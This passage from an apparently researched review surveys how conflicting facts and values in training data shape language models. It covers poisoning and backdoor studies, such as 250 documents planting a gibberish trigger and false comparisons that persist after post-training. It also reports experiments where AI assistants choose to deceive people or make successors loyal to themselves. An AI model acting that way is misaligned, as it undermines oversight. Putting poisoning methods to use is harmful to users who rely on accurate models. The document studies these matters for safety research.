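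The 2:1 ratio described the whole mixture and need not have held for each fact. If it had, a model that matched frequencies and picked the most probable option would have kept all its original answers. In two of the three kinds of conflict, the new fact also did not contradict the original. One kind gave the new fact a future date, such as Elon Musk running Google in 2035, and the other attached it to a different person with the same name. Part of the drop may therefore have come from models ignoring the date or the description.

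In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) used more direct contradictions. They paired each of 52 well-established facts with a plausible false version, such as that the tiger, not the cheetah, is the fastest animal. They wrote both versions in many styles, from forum posts to academic prose, and continued pretraining four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on these texts alone.

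The models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time when 10% of the passages were false, and 27–33% of the time when half were. The rate exceeded 55% only when at least 90% of the passages were false, although the paper's abstract says this happened with as few as 50%. About 25–35% of answers typically matched neither version. Excluding those, the false share works out to roughly 7–14% when 10% of the passages were false and 36–51% when half were, close to the 10% and 50% that frequency matching would predict.

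The models' answers about concrete, common facts shifted more than their answers about specialised ones, and often flipped suddenly after a long stable period. When asked the same questions in Russian, the models also gave fewer correct answers, but they were more likely to give an unclear answer than the false one.

Writing out intermediate steps did not correct the errors. Early in training, the models recalled the false fact and reasoned consistently from it. For example, a model asked to justify an atomic number of 4 for helium explained that helium has four protons. This could count as reasoning under the operational definition used earlier, even though the premise was wrong. Later in training, the explanations broke down into repetition.

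Churina and colleagues' doses are shares of a text about 52 facts, whereas a web corpus covers millions of subjects. In a January 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber, Oermann and colleagues used a far smaller dose, adding AI-generated medical misinformation to the Pile, an open pretraining dataset. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation, and harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%. The increase was small, but they had replaced only 0.001% of the tokens.

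NYU Langone, Oermann's institution, reports that the most popular open tests of medical models did not detect the problem. It mentions GPT-4 and Llama 2 as targets, but outsiders can't change GPT-4's pretraining data, so the result applies to models the researchers could train themselves. The team also built a checker that compares a model's output with a database of medical relationships, and it caught 91.9% of the harmful content in a simulation.

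General tests probably miss such changes because few of their questions concern the altered facts. In Churina and colleagues' experiments, scores on TruthfulQA and a test of harmlessness stayed largely stable while the models were learning that hockey players hit a ball instead of a puck. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday situations, fell sharply, but a developer could not tell from a low score which facts had changed.

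### Why the share of the whole corpus can mislead

A model's answer to a question depends mainly on training text about the same subject. Suppose that 10 million of the 100 billion tokens in a corpus discuss vaccine safety. Replacing one million of them with falsehoods changes 0.001% of the corpus but 10% of the text about vaccine safety. For a narrower question, such as whether a particular ingredient causes a rare disease, the false articles could be most of the text, as with the propaganda on little-covered subjects discussed earlier.

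A small percentage of the training data can also contain a lot of text about each claim. In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. In one experiment, 0.1% of the tokens promoted one side of 50 product comparisons and the wrong side of 50 factual ones. That is 100 million tokens, or about a million per comparison if they were spread evenly. The vaccine experiment used about a million false tokens in total.

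The experiment measured whether a model gave the promoted answer a higher probability than the alternative. The effect was still detectable after post-training. A 7-billion-parameter model generated the answer that Texas is slightly smaller than California, along with made-up areas for both states that fit this claim. By contrast, Graf and colleagues found that post-training removed most of the effect of misleading web comments. The false documents in the newer experiment were much closer in form to the test questions, which may explain the difference.

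Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. They added altered documents that taught the models to write gibberish after a particular string of characters, called a trigger. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally. They found that 250 of these documents had a similar effect on models of every size, while 100 were not enough. The experiment did not test beliefs, so it does not show that 250 web pages can make any model believe a falsehood.

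If the trigger string appears only in the altered documents, gibberish follows it every time, however much ordinary text the corpus contains. By contrast, a false claim about vaccines appears in the same contexts as accurate text about vaccines, and a larger corpus normally contains more accurate text. The result might carry over to a claim about something that no other document mentions, but it gives little reason to expect that 250 documents could make a model get a well-known fact wrong.

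Souly and colleagues also used the trigger to make a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model switch from English to German. The number of altered documents again mattered more than their share, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the behaviour. They point out that larger models train on more clean text but also need fewer examples to learn, which could help explain why the required number hardly changed with size.

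The table compares the doses in these experiments, using the lowest dose where an experiment tested several. The last two token counts are estimates based on the size of each training run.

| Study | Altered share of training text | Altered tokens | Competing text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, 13-billion model | 0.00016% | 420,000 | Almost none | Gibberish after the trigger |
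| Alber and colleagues | 0.001% | 1 million | Accurate text on vaccines | 4.8% more harmful content |
| Zhang, Rando and colleagues | 0.1% | 100 million | Ordinary text on the same subjects | False comparisons persisted after post-training |
| Churina and colleagues | 10% | 1.2 million | Nine true passages for each false one | 5–9% false answers |
| Su and colleagues | 33% | 350 million | Two original passages for each conflicting one | About 40% fewer original answers in two models |

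The measures in the table differ too much to give a single threshold. The table does show that neither the share nor the number of tokens is enough to predict the effect without knowing how much competing accurate text the training data contained.

### Style and source

Li and colleagues found that their Llama 2 model's preference for newspaper style over novels depended heavily on the type of fact. The model gave the newspaper version the higher probability in 80% of tests on birth dates but only 55% of tests on employers. They also compared four models with about 7 billion parameters each, two trained mainly for English and two for Chinese. All four favoured newspapers over social media, in 57% to 77% of tests. This preference was stronger in larger Pythia models.

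Even when the training texts didn't conflict, Llama 2 learned facts faster from newspaper-style and scientific text than from more casual text. This might help models learn accurate claims from the web, where carefully written text is often carefully checked, but it would also help them learn polished falsehoods.

Models can also pick up less obvious signs of reliability. In another test, Li and colleagues attributed every biography to the same invented publication and varied only the volume number. Either the volumes below 1,000 agreed with most of the other text and the later ones did not, or the reverse. The model learned to favour the volumes that agreed, even though this meant comparing numbers rather than recognising a name.

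The model developed similar internal representations for newspapers that agreed with each other when the newspaper's name came at the start of each biography, but not when it came at the end. These models predict text from left to right, so a name at the end can't help them predict the facts before it. Many web pages name their sources in a footer or a closing note, which would make this kind of learning harder.

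As with the meaningless strings in the experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, no text told the model which sources were reliable.

### Claims labelled false

Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of explicit warnings using six invented claims, including one that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. They wrote documents that reported each claim and surrounded the text with detailed warnings that the story was fabricated. For each claim, they trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, on the documents.

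The belief rate was the share of answers to 50 questions per claim that treated the claim as true. It rose from 2.5% before training to 88.6% after training on the documents with warnings. Training on the same documents without warnings raised it to 92.4%, so the warnings made hardly any difference. Repeating them before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim also had little effect. Mayne and colleagues call this negation neglect, and they also found it in Kimi K2.5 and GPT-4.1.

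The model could interpret the warnings when they were in its prompt. Given the same documents there, it accepted the claims in only 15.3% of its answers. The failure therefore lay in what it retained from training. Other labels also failed when a smaller Qwen3.5 model was trained on them: documents that described the claims as fiction or as very unlikely raised its belief rate from 12% to more than 97%.

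The wording of a denial mattered much more than the number of warnings. When the documents also gave the correct version, naming Noah Lyles as the real winner, the belief rate was 39.9%. When they put the denial in the same sentence as the claim, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win", the rate was 0% for one of the two claims tested and 7% for the other. The second claim was about an invented man who was "not a dentist". The model denied that he was a dentist in open-ended answers but still tended to write "dentist" when filling in a blank.

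The training objective explains part of this. If a document warns that a story is false and then says that Sheeran won, predicting that Sheeran won still lowers the model's loss. In principle, the model could learn to make that prediction only after a warning and to deny the claim everywhere else. Mayne and colleagues showed that such a solution exists by adding 150 questions with answers that did not support the claim. The model learned to deny the claim, and its loss on new documents of the same kind stayed at 1.12.

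But when Mayne and colleagues removed the extra questions and continued training on the documents, the solution did not last and the belief rate quickly rose again. They conclude that models are biased towards representing such claims as true, but don't know where the bias comes from. Frequency matching alone can't explain the result, because both solutions predicted the documents equally well.

The finding is a problem for source inference, which assumes that a model learns different things from reliable and unreliable text. Mayne and colleagues say that any such mechanism either does not generalise widely or is weaker than people might expect. The finding also affects how useful fact-checks are as training data. An article that repeats a rumour at length under the heading "False" might teach the model the rumour, while one that states what happened would be safer.

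In the main experiments, the model was trained on many documents about one claim, and none of the new training data gave the true account. The results apply most directly to this kind of concentrated training, and perhaps to obscure rumours that appear only in articles debunking them. Models would constantly confuse fiction with fact if negation neglect worked the same way in pretraining, but chatbots treat Harry Potter as fictional even though the novels rarely say so. Pretraining also includes many other documents that discuss Harry Potter as a series of books and films, so the model has a consistent alternative to learn.

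### Stating a falsehood and learning it

A model can give a false answer and still retain the fact. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained models on answers that contradicted what the models had already learned. The models then stated the false answers, but in multiple-choice tests they still gave the true ones a higher probability. Presenting a false claim as part of a coherent story changed the models more deeply than instructing them to assert it. This fits the results from artificial corpora, in which models were more likely to adopt errors that agreed with each other.

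The mismatch unexpectedly made models misbehave on unrelated questions. The more a model still favoured the true fact after training on the false one, the more it misbehaved. A developer who updates a model with a new fact would therefore want to check both its answers and the probabilities it gives to the old and new versions.

Churina and colleagues did check the probabilities in their experiments, and at high doses these changed along with the answers. They also decoded the models' predictions layer by layer. In the 3-billion-parameter model, most of the damage was in the last third of its 36 layers. On the question about the fastest animal, the model favoured "cheetah" until layer 26, then switched to "tiger". Replacing the activations in a late layer with those of an undamaged copy restored the correct preference in up to 56.8% of cases. The repair was less effective when the false preference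 was strong.

Pham and colleagues found that uncertainty about conflicting biographies appeared in the last few layers, and tested whether those layers affected the answer. They copied the activations of a single attention layer, which moves information between tokens, from the model trained on one biography per person into the model trained on conflicting ones. For invented people, copying the most effective layer switched the answer to the one in the single biography in 21% of cases for GPT-2 XL and 59–67% for three other models. For real-world facts, it switched the answer in 14% of cases for GPT-2 XL and 27–43% for the others.

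Intervening on individual attention heads, the smaller units within these layers, worked better. Amplifying the heads that contributed most to one answer produced that answer in 84–99% of cases for invented people and 48–78% for real-world facts. But different conflicts depended on different heads. When Pham and colleagues intervened only on heads that mattered across many conflicts, they changed at most 52% of answers about invented people and 29% of answers about real-world facts.

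The results suggest that a model has separate circuits for the competing facts and that the prompt determines which circuit has the stronger effect. On this account, nothing in the model compares the evidence for the two claims. The search could have missed a shared mechanism, because it covered only attention heads and used a fairly crude rule to select them. The models had at most 4 billion parameters and wrote no intermediate steps, so a larger model might still compare claims when it reasons at length.

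### Whether the prompt can override training

If the prompt affects which version a model uses, supplying an accurate document should help, and it did in Su and colleagues' experiment. When they put the original passage before each question, the models performed as well as they had originally, however much conflicting material they had trained on. This was an easy case, since the models had known these facts before and each passage stated the answer.

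In *DYNAMICQA*, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested whether some facts are harder to override than others. They used edit records from Wikidata and Wikipedia to sort facts into three groups: static facts with no recorded changes, facts that change over time, and disputed facts that editors had changed back and forth. They put each question to three models of about 7 billion parameters, with and without a passage containing an answer, which they had sometimes altered. The table shows how often a model switched to the answer in the passage.

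| Type of fact | Llama 2 | Mistral | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 78% | 71% | 61% |
| Changing | 61% | 52% | 45% |
| Disputed | 64% | 63% | 60% |

All three models adopted new answers less often for changing facts, which most often need updating. The difference for disputed facts was clear in Llama 2 but very small in Qwen2. Marjanović and colleagues attribute the pattern to conflicting versions in the training data, but they inferred those conflicts from edit histories without examining the data. The number of edits was the best predictor of whether a model would adopt a passage's answer, but all their predictors together explained only about 14% of the variation.

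The models also knew few of these facts already. Without a passage, Llama 2 correctly answered only 13% of the static questions and 10% of the changing ones. Many of the switches therefore replaced a wrong guess, so the results are weaker evidence of how easily a passage can change a model's answer when the model has learned the fact well.

Passages within a prompt can also conflict. When Su and colleagues gave models one passage that agreed with their training and one that did not, the models generally favoured the one that agreed. But the order of the passages also mattered, especially for larger models, although a passage's position, like the formality of its prose, is a poor guide to whether it is true. With the conflicting passage placed last, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 kept its original answer in 56% of the cases where it chose one of the two answers, while the 70-billion-parameter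 model did so in only 39%.

Reading a claim in a prompt usually affects a model less deeply than training on it, as the experiments with labelled falsehoods showed. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to close this gap by training a model on documents about many invented facts. Each document began with the relevant fact, so that the model would learn to treat any fact in that position as something it already knew. On some tests, the model came close to one trained separately on documents about each fact, and on others it fell short. The belief rate was still rising as the researchers added more training facts, so training can partly change how a model treats a claim in its prompt.

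## Conflicting values in the corpus and in the model

In the experiments with false documents, the researchers knew the right answer, for example that a helium atom has two protons. With value variance, or disagreement about values, there is often no agreed answer. If 60% of the writers in a corpus accept euthanasia and 40% reject it, a model can reproduce the split, give the majority view or write something in between. Researchers have no uncontested way to mark any of these as correct.

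### What averaging does to values

Low-temperature sampling improves factual answers because it removes scattered errors, but it also suppresses the view of the 40% who reject euthanasia. Greedy decoding gives the majority view every time, even though the people who wrote the minority view may have made no mistake. This is a majority of the text, which can differ from a majority of people because some groups write far more than others.

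A blended answer can be even less representative. Suppose half the authors rate a policy 1 out of 5 and the other half rate it 5. The average is 3, which none of them chose. Pretraining pushes a model to give 1 and 5 equal probability rather than predict the average, because that split gives the lowest loss. But a chatbot may still answer close to 3 if its post-training rewards balanced answers.

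Majority views may be inconsistent with each other even when every author's views are consistent. Suppose a third of authors rank liberty first, then equality, then tradition. Another third rank equality first, then tradition, then liberty, and the rest rank tradition first, then liberty, then equality. Two-thirds then prefer liberty to equality, two-thirds prefer equality to tradition, and two-thirds prefer tradition to liberty. A model that followed the majority on each pair would have circular preferences. This problem, known as Condorcet's paradox, can't arise if all the options lie on a single scale, such as left to right, and every author prefers options closer to their own position.

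### Whether some moral claims are true

The lack of an agreed answer doesn't prove that there is no right answer. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, for example that it is wrong to torture a child for fun. They point out that people also disagree about vaccines, and that many moral disputes are partly about facts. They also argue that the abolition of slavery looks like the correction of a mistake, and that people can be mistaken only if there is a right answer.

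Critics reply that people can agree on all the facts about euthanasia and still disagree about whether it is acceptable, and that no observation seems able to settle the disagreement. Some add that evolution and upbringing would have given us much the same moral beliefs whether or not those beliefs were true. Realists answer that evolution also gave us the ability to reason, which we can use to correct the beliefs we started with.

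Philosophers who reject realism disagree about what should replace it. Error theorists think that people use moral claims to describe moral facts, but that there are no such facts. Expressivists think a moral claim mainly expresses an attitude, such as disapproval. Relativists think a moral claim can be true, but only by the standards of a particular society or person. Constructivists think moral truths depend on what people would accept under suitable conditions, such as choosing rules without knowing their own place in society.

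These views have different implications for a model trained on conflicting text. If realism is right, some of the variation in values is noise, and a moral mistake that a whole society shares is a coherent error that can't be corrected by counting how many texts hold each view. If relativism is right, a model that works out which society a text comes from and answers by its standards may be doing all that it should. A constructivist would want the model to derive its verdict from a fair procedure. An expressivist would say there is no fact to recover, but could still object if the model's attitudes conflicted with each other. Experimenters can study what models choose, and how consistently, without deciding between these views.

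### Political text in open corpora

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025, revised September 2026), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues compared the politics of training data with that of the resulting models. They chose OLMo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia, three open model families whose training data do not overlap. They set aside the code and mathematics subsets, drew a uniform random sample of 200,000 documents from each large corpus (500,000 from the largest), and then removed documents that were not in English.

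The language models Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 together labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. On average, 5.4% of the documents in the pretraining corpora were left- or right-leaning, compared with about 2.5% in the post-training data. The table also shows how closely each dataset's stances on eight policy issues matched those of the model trained on it.

| Training data | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio | Correlation with model |
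|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, end of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 0.66 |
| Example answers | OLMo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.29 | 0.96 |
| Preference pairs | OLMo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.47 | 0.93 |

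Left-leaning documents were 1.66 to 6.29 times as common as right-leaning ones. The highest ratio comes from the example answers used to train OLMo 3 to act as an assistant. In pretraining data, the ratio never exceeded 2.55.

The classifier made many errors, especially on left-leaning text. On 2,923 American news articles that people had labelled, it found 75% of the right-leaning ones but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. On a smaller set of documents from the training data, it found 89% of the right-leaning ones and 81% of the left-leaning ones. Ceron and colleagues conclude that they may have underestimated the amount of left-leaning text.

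Neutral documents mislabelled as political could matter more. In the news test, the classifier called 14% of neutral articles left- or right-leaning. Web pages about recipes or football are probably easier to recognise as neutral, but neutral text makes up about 95% of the corpora. If the classifier mislabelled 2% of it, those documents would make up about a third of everything it counted as political. The smaller test contained no neutral documents, so it could not measure this error on web text.

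As a check, Ceron and colleagues looked at which news outlets the documents came from. Among documents from outlets with a known leaning, 80–86% came from left-leaning ones. But 74 of the 94 outlets on their list counted as left-leaning, and they checked only documents that the classifier had already labeled political. The check is therefore better evidence for the direction of the skew than for its size.

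### What a correlation over eight issues can support

To measure the models' stances, Ceron and colleagues used 239 policy statements from websites that help voters in seven European countries choose a party. One statement proposed free childcare for at least three days a week. The researchers gave the models each statement in 72 versions, including paraphrases and reversals, and sampled 30 answers to each version. They averaged the answers into a score between −1 (always opposed) and 1 (always in favour) for each of eight issues, such as environmental protection, social welfare and restrictions on migration.

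For the training data, another language model judged whether each document supported or opposed a policy. If $S$ documents support it and $O$ oppose it, the corpus has a stance of

$$\frac{S - O}{S + O}.$$

The two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.88 across seven model-dataset pairs. The table omits the seventh pair, the final version of OLMo 3 with the same preference data, which also had a correlation of 0.93.

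Each of these correlations is based on only eight points. The 95% confidence interval for Falcon2 runs from 0.46 to 0.98, and the one for Pythia includes zero, partly because Pythia gave many invalid answers. Five of the seven pairs involve versions of OLMo 3, so those five are not independent confirmations.

The choice of issues also makes a high correlation easy to achieve. Supporting the policy is the left-leaning position on four of the issues and the right-leaning position on the other four. Based on the paper's document counts for RefinedWeb, a model that took the left-leaning side of all eight with equal strength would have a correlation of about 0.91 with that corpus, higher than Falcon2's actual 0.88. The result is therefore good evidence that models and corpora lean the same way overall, but weak evidence that a model copies the strength of opinion on each issue.

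The match between Falcon2's stances and those in its pretraining corpus does not show that the model's stances come from that corpus. The stances of the four pretraining corpora correlate with each other at 0.96 on average, so Falcon2 would probably match a corpus it never trained on almost as well. This similarity could help explain why models from different developers have similar politics. Ceron and colleagues describe the link between corpus and model as associative and do not say that changing the data would change the models proportionally.

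### Changing the corpus on purpose

A causal claim needs an experiment that changes the training text and holds everything else fixed. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this for text about AI in *Alignment Pretraining*. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. One model trained on ordinary data, and another on data with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more trained on ordinary data plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents described AI systems behaving well for one model and behaving badly for the other.

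They then gave each model scenarios in which an AI assistant had to choose between two actions. In the misaligned option, the assistant typically pursued its own ends, for instance by deceiving people or making its successor loyal to itself. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in one set of questions but not the other.

| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, situations in the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
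|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The drop from 40% to 6% is the most informative result, because the model could not have learned those answers from documents about the same scenarios. The drop fits source inference. The prompt described the model as an AI assistant, and the model had been trained on documents about many well-behaved assistants, so it predicted that this one would behave well too.

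Stories about badly behaved AI had a much smaller effect, and none on the second set of questions, possibly because the web already contains many such stories, so adding more taught the model little. The documents about good behaviour also often described an AI considering the harmful action and rejecting it, which gave the model reasons as well as examples.

Tice and colleagues trained only one model in each condition, so they can't estimate how much the results would vary by chance. More importantly, they changed what the text said about AI but not the conflicts between human values in it. Their experiment suggests that a small share of the pretraining corpus can change which actions a model prefers, but it does not show that halving the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning text would move a model to the right. Testing that would require pretraining matched models on different political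 mixtures, which would be expensive because each of Tice and colleagues' runs took about 20,000 hours of computing on high-end chips.

### What post-training changes

Post-training can also shift values, but it starts from a model that already has leanings. In Ceron and colleagues' study, OLMo 3's base model leaned the same way as its later versions on every issue, though less strongly. The example answers used in post-training took a significantly stronger stance than the pretraining data on five of the eight issues. The later versions may have shown stronger leanings partly because they were better at answering survey questions, since base models often fail to follow instructions.

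In Tice and colleagues' experiment, models pretrained on different data still behaved differently after identical post-training. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary data. The model pretrained on text about badly behaved AI also did better than the ordinary one, although it had done worse before post-training. A base model's values are therefore an unreliable guide to the finished chatbot's. Only a small part of the post-training data concerned safety, mainly dangerous or toxic requests, so training aimed at these scenarios might have narrowed the gap.

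Developers can also target values directly. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a model towards the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, with members based on US census data. This reduced the model's political bias, including in situations outside the training. Values can also shift unintentionally. For example, training on insecure code can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions. Tice and colleagues found that their documents about well-behaved AI did not protect against this kind of change.

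### The case for consistent preferences

All this assumes that a model has values stable enough to measure. Mazeika and colleagues made the best-known case that it does. They asked 23 models which outcome they preferred in pairs drawn from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. They repeated each comparison with the options in both orders.

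They then tried to summarise each model's choices with a utility function, which gives every outcome a score so that the model prefers outcomes with higher scores. To allow for some inconsistency, each outcome $x$ had an average score $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$. For two outcomes $x$ and $y$, they divided the gap between the averages by the combined spread:

$$d = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}.$$

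The model then prefers $x$ with probability $\Phi(d)$, the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $d$. This probability is 50% when the average scores are equal and approaches 100% as the gap grows.

This summary predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Cycles, in which a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$, made up less than 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. Choosing at random between each pair would produce cycles in a quarter of triples. In free-form questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time.

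Larger models' preferences were also more alike, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models trained on overlapping data. If so, a model could have consistent preferences without having formed values of its own. When most disagreement in a corpus runs along one left–right scale, the majority views are consistent, and a model that learned them would also have few preference cycles.

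Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, retested this with 11 countries. GPT-4o again ranked some countries above others when it had to favour one, but it answered "No preference" for every pair when given that option.

Khan and colleagues conclude that the ranking resulted largely from the forced choice. But a person with a real bias might also choose the neutral option, and post-training may have taught GPT-4o that it is the acceptable reply. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model may deny such preferences when asked directly. The retest shows that GPT-4o's preference was either too weak or too well hidden to appear when the model could decline to choose.

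### When small changes alter the answer

Khan and colleagues found similar instability in ordinary surveys. They put 180 opinion questions to five models and reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for a number instead of the option's text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the average answers of people in 15 countries. That threshold is fairly low, because averaging by country removes most of the disagreement between individuals. Shifts of this size are still a serious problem for any study that claims a model has, say, Japanese rather than Brazilian values.

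In another experiment, the models compared job application letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to reflect cultural values such as individualism or collectivism. Telling a model that it was a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach significantly changed its ratings on three of six cultural dimensions. People in these roles might reasonably judge a letter differently, so the change is weaker evidence of instability than the effect of reversing the options.

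Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They gave models about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, with paraphrases, translations into four languages, and both multiple-choice and open-ended versions. Models with at least 34 billion parameters were relatively consistent across all of these. The average inconsistency between related questions was 0.19 for the chat version of Llama 3 and 0.29 for people, on a measure where 0 means identical answers and about 0.46 means a complete reversal.

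The comparison with people favours the models because Moore and colleagues used a model's probability for each option but had only one choice from each person. A model's shift from 55% to 45% therefore barely counted as inconsistency, while a person's change of mind counted in full. The same issue affects their finding that base models are generally more consistent than chat models. A base model that always gives "yes" a probability of 60% is perfectly consistent by this measure, but it has matched a frequency rather than taken a firm position.

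Models answered least consistently on contested topics. The chat version of Llama 3 scored about 0.4 on euthanasia and 0 on women's rights, while its base version scored about 0.2 and 0.1. The corpus may explain some of this pattern, but the gap between topics is much larger after post-training. Moore and colleagues could not examine the post-training data to find out why.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether models' preferences extend sensibly to new cases. They took 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. For instance, a model that prefers a modest gain in religious freedom to some alternative should also prefer a larger gain to that alternative.

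When models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they chose the better one 97% of the time on average. But when the versions were compared with the fixed alternatives, only 59.5% of the models' preference curves rose or stayed level throughout as the outcome improved. A model could therefore choose the better of two outcomes in a direct comparison, yet choose it less often than the worse one against the same alternative.

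This test can be too strict, because a single small dip counts as a failure even though most curves rose overall. It can also be too lenient, because a flat curve passes. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1% with reasoning on, but its curves were notably flat, so some of its apparent coherence may come from its answers not depending on how good the outcome was.

Without reasoning, the models passed 68% of the time on outcomes about life and species, but only 40% on religion and 38% on personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce contradictions in their training data, where people disagree more about religion and freedom. If so, the gap would be a clear effect of value variance, but they did not measure disagreement in any corpus.

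Larger models were not reliably more coherent, contrary to what Mazeika and colleagues found. Reasoning before answering raised the smallest GPT-5.4 model's score from 25.3% to 58.2% and the largest's from 41.3% to 58.6%. GLM-4.5's score, however, fell from 79.5% to 70.7%. The gains tended to be small on religion and personal freedom. Reasoning can make a model apply a preference more consistently, but it helps less if the model has no settled preference.

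Even repeating the same prompt can change a model's answer to a subjective question. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) ran each query five times at a low temperature of 0.2. When choosing an emoji for a social media post, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 changed their answers on more than half of the queries, while their answers to mathematics problems stayed highly consistent. Frequency matching would predict this variation because several emojis can suit one post, but the result is weak evidence about moral values. By contrast, *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found that prompt wording moderately affected how models described their values but hardly affected decisions that required applying one.

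The two sides of the dispute often measure different things. Models have broad leanings that persist through many changes of wording, and they usually rank very different outcomes in a consistent order. Their answers are much less dependable when the options are close, the topic is contested or the format changes. A single survey can therefore show a model's broad leanings but not its exact position.

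### The effects of language and role

If models infer who is speaking, as the persona hypothesis proposes, naming a nationality should change their values. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) compared four models' answers with responses to the World Values Survey, a large international survey of beliefs. Naming a country generally changed the models' answers more than changing the language did, but it did not always bring them closer to the answers of that country's people. Models tended to do better when asked to predict a country's survey results than when asked to play a person from that country, so some of the error may come from how they act out a role rather than from what they know about the country.

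The effect of the prompt's language depends on the model. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) gave three leading models personal dilemmas from ten countries in seven languages. When the prompt was in the local language rather than English, Claude's advice became more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist, while GPT-5.4's hardly changed. If models simply adopted the values of the people who write in the prompt's language, all three should have shifted in the same direction. Differences in post-training could explain why they did not, but the study did not test this.

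*Calibrated to Whom?* (Asseri and Asseri, 2026) studied JEV, a model that gives a probability for each answer option instead of writing text. JEV answered a standard values questionnaire as matched Saudi and American personas and without a persona, for a total of 288,000 answers. The difference between the Saudi and American personas had the same direction in all eight versions of the request, although it was smaller in Arabic. An assigned role can therefore have a stable effect even when the exact answers vary. Without a persona, JEV's answers were closer to those of the American personas than to those of the Saudi ones. Age changed the answers about as much as nationality did, which is a reason not to treat a country as having a single set of values.

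### When a value slant changes a factual answer

Bias towards a person or country can also affect which factual claims a model accepts. In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) asked four models to rate six world leaders from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable). The models did not consistently favour the leader of their developer's country. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, rated Xi Jinping higher than the other models did, especially when the question was in Chinese, but it rated Emmanuel Macron higher still. The French model Mistral rated Macron no higher than the others did.

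In a second experiment, the researchers told DeepSeek and GPT-4o how favourably to view a leader, using the same five-point scale. They then asked each model how much it agreed with false or misleading statements, without warning it that they were false. One statement about each leader was flattering and one was damaging. For example, the flattering statement about Donald Trump was that he did not lose the 2020 election, and the damaging statement about Joe Biden was that he had committed fraud to win it.

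Both models agreed more with the flattering statement the more favourably they had to view the leader. A favourable view generally reduced agreement with the damaging statements, but the effect was much weaker in GPT-4o. In DeepSeek, it was close to zero for the statements about Xi and Macron. Chang and colleagues think safeguards against offensive content suppress attacks on leaders more than false praise. If they are right, propaganda that glorifies a leader would be more likely to get past these safeguards than propaganda that attacks one.

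With only 12 statements, the wording of any one could have a large effect. Some also mix fact with opinion, such as the claim that Volodymyr Zelenskyy is the "hero of our time" and personally leads combat missions. A model's agreement could depend more on the praise than on the false claim about combat.

The experiment also assigned the slant in the prompt. A model told to admire Trump may be predicting what an admirer would say, while its own estimate of the facts stays the same. In the historical role-play experiments described earlier, a persona changed what a model asserted far more than it changed the model's internal signals of truth. To test whether a slant learned in training changes a model's estimate of the facts, researchers could train one copy of a model on accurate but favourable articles about a leader and another on accurate but critical ones. If the first copy became more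 likely to accept flattering falsehoods that appeared in neither set, a difference in values alone would have changed its judgement of the facts.

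## How code corpora differ from text

Researchers can test a program by running it, but they have no agreed way to test whether a model's view of euthanasia is correct. A test can show that a sorting function is wrong no matter how many programmers have made the same mistake. Code also tends to come with a record of its corrections, because most programmers use version control, which stores each version of a file with a note on why someone changed it. By contrast, a web page that repeats a myth about vaccines seldom links to a corrected version.

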